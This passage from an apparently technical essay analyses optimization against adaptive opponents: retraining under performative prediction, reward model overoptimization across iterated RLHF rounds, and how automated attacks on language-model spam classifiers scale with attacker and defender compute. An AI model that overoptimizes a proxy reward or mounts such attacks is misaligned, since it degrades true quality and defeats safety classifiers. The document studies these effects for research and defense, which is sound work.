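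The outcome depends on how the player learns as well as on the opponent. If the player predicts the opponent's average bluffing rate over all past sessions instead of its rate in the latest one, the same opponent with s = 1.5 bluffs 24, 39, 27.8, 29.6 and 29.9 percent of the time in the first five sessions. Averaging reduces the player's reaction to each new result, so the swings die out.

A slow opponent has a similar effect. Suppose s is still 1.5 and the player uses only the latest session, but each session the opponent moves only a fifth of the way from its current frequency to its target. The distance from 30 percent then halves every session. Slowness helps because the opponent would otherwise overshoot 30 percent. If the opponent instead bluffed 1.5 points more for every extra point predicted, the prediction would drift away from 30 percent, and a slower response would only delay the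 drift.

### From convergence to a payoff curve

Limited sensitivity rules out the payoff jumps seen in the leader-follower game. Suppose the modeler's payoff changes by at most L when the opponent's behavior moves by one unit. If the modeler changes its model by x, the opponent's behavior moves by at most εx, which changes the payoff by at most Lεx. Experiments against a frozen opponent miss this change. When ε is small, the frozen curve approximates the settled one well for small changes in policy.

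Retraining can converge to a point away from the peak of the curve. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose odds depend partly on the forecast. A visible feature of the coin indicates whether heads or tails is more likely. Suppose that without feedback the more likely side has a probability of 70%, a lean of 20 points from even odds, and that each point of lean in the forecast adds 0.1 points to the true lean. Retraining settles on a lean of 22.2 points. The average squared error is lowest at 25 points, because a bolder forecast increases the true lean, which makes the coin easier to predict. In general, the distance between a stable model and the best one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is now the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data.

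With stronger feedback, the curve can change shape while retraining still converges. If the lean without feedback is 10 points and each point of forecast adds 0.6 points to it, retraining settles on 25 points. The squared error, however, keeps falling at an increasing rate up to a forecast of 50 points and beyond. The best value is therefore at the edge of the allowed range, whereas with a fixed coin it would be in the middle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this can happen even when εβ/γ is below 1, so that condition makes the response predictable but does not guarantee a hump.

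### Sharp and noisy responses

In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one-half and 1 otherwise. No prediction is stable, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Jumps like this also occur in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. The actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

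If the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps, at least one forecast comes true. With both between 0 and 1, a plot of the outcome against the forecast is a continuous line from the left side of a square to the right. The line must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this argument to work from 1954 by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, by Herbert Simon.

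Noise in the opponent's choices can supply this continuity, as it did for the logit follower. In the threshold example, let the probability of a 1 be

1/(1 + exp(κ(θ − 1/2))),

where θ is the prediction and κ is the sharpness of the response. A prediction of one-half is now stable for every κ. The steepest slope of the response is κ/4, so retraining is sure to converge if κ is below 4. At κ = 10, it ends up alternating between predictions of about 1 and 99 percent. Some noise is enough for a stable prediction to exist, but retraining needs more noise to find it.

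Farina and Perdomo obtain a form of stability without any condition on the response. They let the modeler use a mixture, choosing at random among the models it has tried. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. If a no-regret algorithm produced the models, the mixture approaches stability even when the response is discontinuous. For convex losses, the best single model's advantage over the mixture is at most proportional to 1/√T after T rounds, so making it 10 times smaller may take 100 times as many rounds.

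In the threshold example, a modeler who starts with a prediction of 1 and then predicts the average of all past outcomes will predict 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching one-half. The outcomes still alternate between 0 and 1. The squared error approaches 0.25 per round, the same as from predicting one-half for every toss of a fair coin. This mix of outcomes is stable because no other fixed prediction does better than one-half on an equal number of zeros and ones, but the modeler has not learned to predict the next outcome.

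The same proof applies to opponents who learn, because it covers several modelers learning at once and responses that depend on the whole history of models. But the comparison treats the data as given. A different model would have drawn different responses from the opponent, and a modeler choosing how hard to optimize needs to know those responses. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with cases where the stable solution is the worst available once the response is taken into account. They also note that when εβ/γ is above 1, finding a single stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Their theorem establishes a regular average over time, but not a curve of payoff against optimization.

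### Refitting a reward model between rounds

Iterated reward model training falls between optimizing against a fixed target and optimizing against an adaptive opponent. Developers optimize a language model against a proxy reward model, collect new comparisons of its answers, train a new proxy and optimize again. The proxy changes in response to the language model, but it always approximates the same standard of quality.

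Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict how much this should help. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, in k rounds of equal length. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score. Here α and β are the coefficients of the overoptimization curve, and β has nothing to do with smoothness. Adding up the k rounds gives

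R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

so k rounds should gain βd log k over a single round that covers the same distance. The term in α is the same for any number of rounds. On their interpretation, repeated refitting therefore does not reduce the loss from ordinary noise in the proxy.

For example, if α is 3 and β is 1, a single round peaks at d = 7.4 with a gold score of 7.4. Four rounds that cover the same distance should reach 17.6. If the policy goes further, the four-round score peaks at 29.6, at d = 29.6. Under the formula, k rounds make the peak k times as high and k times as far out, but this growth cannot continue indefinitely.

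The prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds, because the formula breaks down at very short distances, but they did not run the experiment.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and the proxies 70 or 160 million. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimized the policy against it. They compared several ways of carrying data, proxies and policies from one round to the next.

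The best-performing method pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original version in each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero when the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was much smaller. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores separated again at high divergence.

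When the researchers instead continued from the latest policy, the damage from one round carried over into the next, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Interpolating between earlier and later policies did better, but it could not undo the damage in the most severely overoptimized runs.

These results agree with Gao and colleagues that refitting helps, but they do not cleanly test the formula. The best method restarted the policy, so distances did not add up across rounds. The policies that were continued trained for thousands of steps in every round, whereas the formula divides a fixed total distance into shorter stages as the number of rounds grows. The shrinking gains are also consistent with the formula, because its log k factor rises by 0.69 from one round to two but by only 0.29 from three to four.

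More importantly, the true target stayed fixed, so old comparisons remained correct and pooling them with new ones could only add information. Similarly, averaging past sessions was effective against the overcorrecting poker player because that player's rule for responding never changed. If the rule changes, pooled data describe an average opponent that the modeler may never face.

### Attack and defense compute

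Attacks on language models come closer to a contest between two adapting sides. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied text classifiers, such as spam filters, and automated attacks that alter the text until the model misclassifies it. The attack success rate rose smoothly with the amount of computation the attacker used, across tasks, model sizes and types of attack.

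They then trained the classifiers to resist attacks. In each round, they attacked the current model, added the altered texts to its training data, trained it further and saved a copy. On several tasks, five rounds cut the success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. Against these hardened models, success still rose smoothly with the attacker's compute, though reaching the same rate took more compute. For every model size they studied, doubling both sides' compute favored the attacker. That advantage shrank as models grew, so it could eventually reverse.

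*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) used the same data to estimate how the compute needed for defense grows with model size. Canale registered the method before looking at the outcomes. On the spam task, he used eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and measured the compute needed to bring attack success down to 10 percent or less. That compute grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95 percent interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model 10 times as large needs about 4 times as much compute to defend. As a share of the compute originally used to train the model, it fell from about 0.3 percent to 0.03 percent.

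In a small test of extrapolation, Canale fitted this trend without the largest model, and that model's measured value fell within the predicted range. Fits on three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49.

The exponent may be too low, because the smaller models trained for more rounds against attacks that strengthened more gradually, which probably raised the compute they needed to reach the target. The four smallest sizes shared one training recipe, but their estimate is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. The exponent also depends on the defense. When the models trained against a weaker type of attack, none of them reached the target against the stronger one, so there was no exponent to estimate.

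In all of these measurements, the defender had learned between saved copies but did not change while the attacker searched, so each curve of success against attacker compute is a frozen curve. A settled curve would require retraining the defender after every increase in the attacker's effort. An accumulated curve would also require counting the attacks that succeeded while the defender retrained.

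The horizontal axis also differs, showing the attacker's compute instead of KL divergence. A longer search may end with a text that differs only slightly from the original, and these experiments provide no way to convert between the two quantities.

The attacks also give no reason to expect a score that rises and then falls, because they query the real classifier. The attacker optimizes the gold score directly, so it has no proxy to overoptimize, and it can keep the best text it has found so far. Testing for overoptimization would require running the search against a learned copy of the classifier and then trying the results on the original. The attack experiments are good evidence that search against a frozen opponent has smooth returns, but they do not test what happens when the attacker's model of the opponent is wrong.

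### The conditions and their support

Five conditions make a regular curve more likely. Some have proofs behind them, but usually for simpler settings than a real match.

| Condition | What becomes regular | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Small responses | Refitting settles on one model, and the settled payoff has no jumps | Proved when εβ/γ is below 1. That real opponents meet this condition is a conjecture. |
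| Slow responses | Payoff changes gradually during a match | Proved for opponents that follow replicator dynamics in zero-sum games. Conjectured for others. |
| Noisy best responses | Jumps become slopes, and a stable prediction exists | Proved for continuous responses. That real opponents are noisy enough for useful forecasts is a conjecture. |
| Averaging over many opponents | The average payoff across a population | Conjectured for overoptimization curves. |
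| Opponents that can be frozen | The frozen payoff | Proved for small changes in policy. Measured for reward models and for attacks on classifiers. |

The first three conditions concern the opponent's behavior, which the modeler usually cannot choose, but the modeler can sometimes arrange the last two. Saved copies of the opponent let the modeler measure a frozen curve as precisely as it likes, although a copy of a consistent deceiver is just as misleading as the original.

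Averaging over many opponents can smooth the abrupt drop in the earlier leader-follower game. In that game, the follower switches when the leader plays U more than two-thirds of the time, and the leader loses 2 points. If the leader instead faces many followers whose payoffs differ slightly, each follower switches at its own threshold. When these thresholds follow a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve, the leader's average payoff follows exactly the same smooth curve as it would against a single noisy follower. If 80 percent of the thresholds lie between 0.59 and 0.74, the curve matches the one for κ = 10, with its peak at 0.53.

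A leader who draws new followers at random for each test could measure this curve. Near the middle of the slope, about half the followers have switched, and their results differ by 2 points from those of the followers who haven't. With 100 followers per test, the standard error of the average is 0.1. The curve would therefore predict the average for the next 100 followers well, but any one of them would still switch suddenly. The reward model curves are likewise regular over many prompts but irregular for a single riddle.

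The argument holds only if the thresholds are spread out and the followers act independently. If most followers rely on the same program, they may all switch at the same point, and the average will jump too. Followers who share information can also learn from tests on one another. Even when a population's average behavior is steady, its average cost can be well above the equilibrium cost, as in chaotic congestion games.
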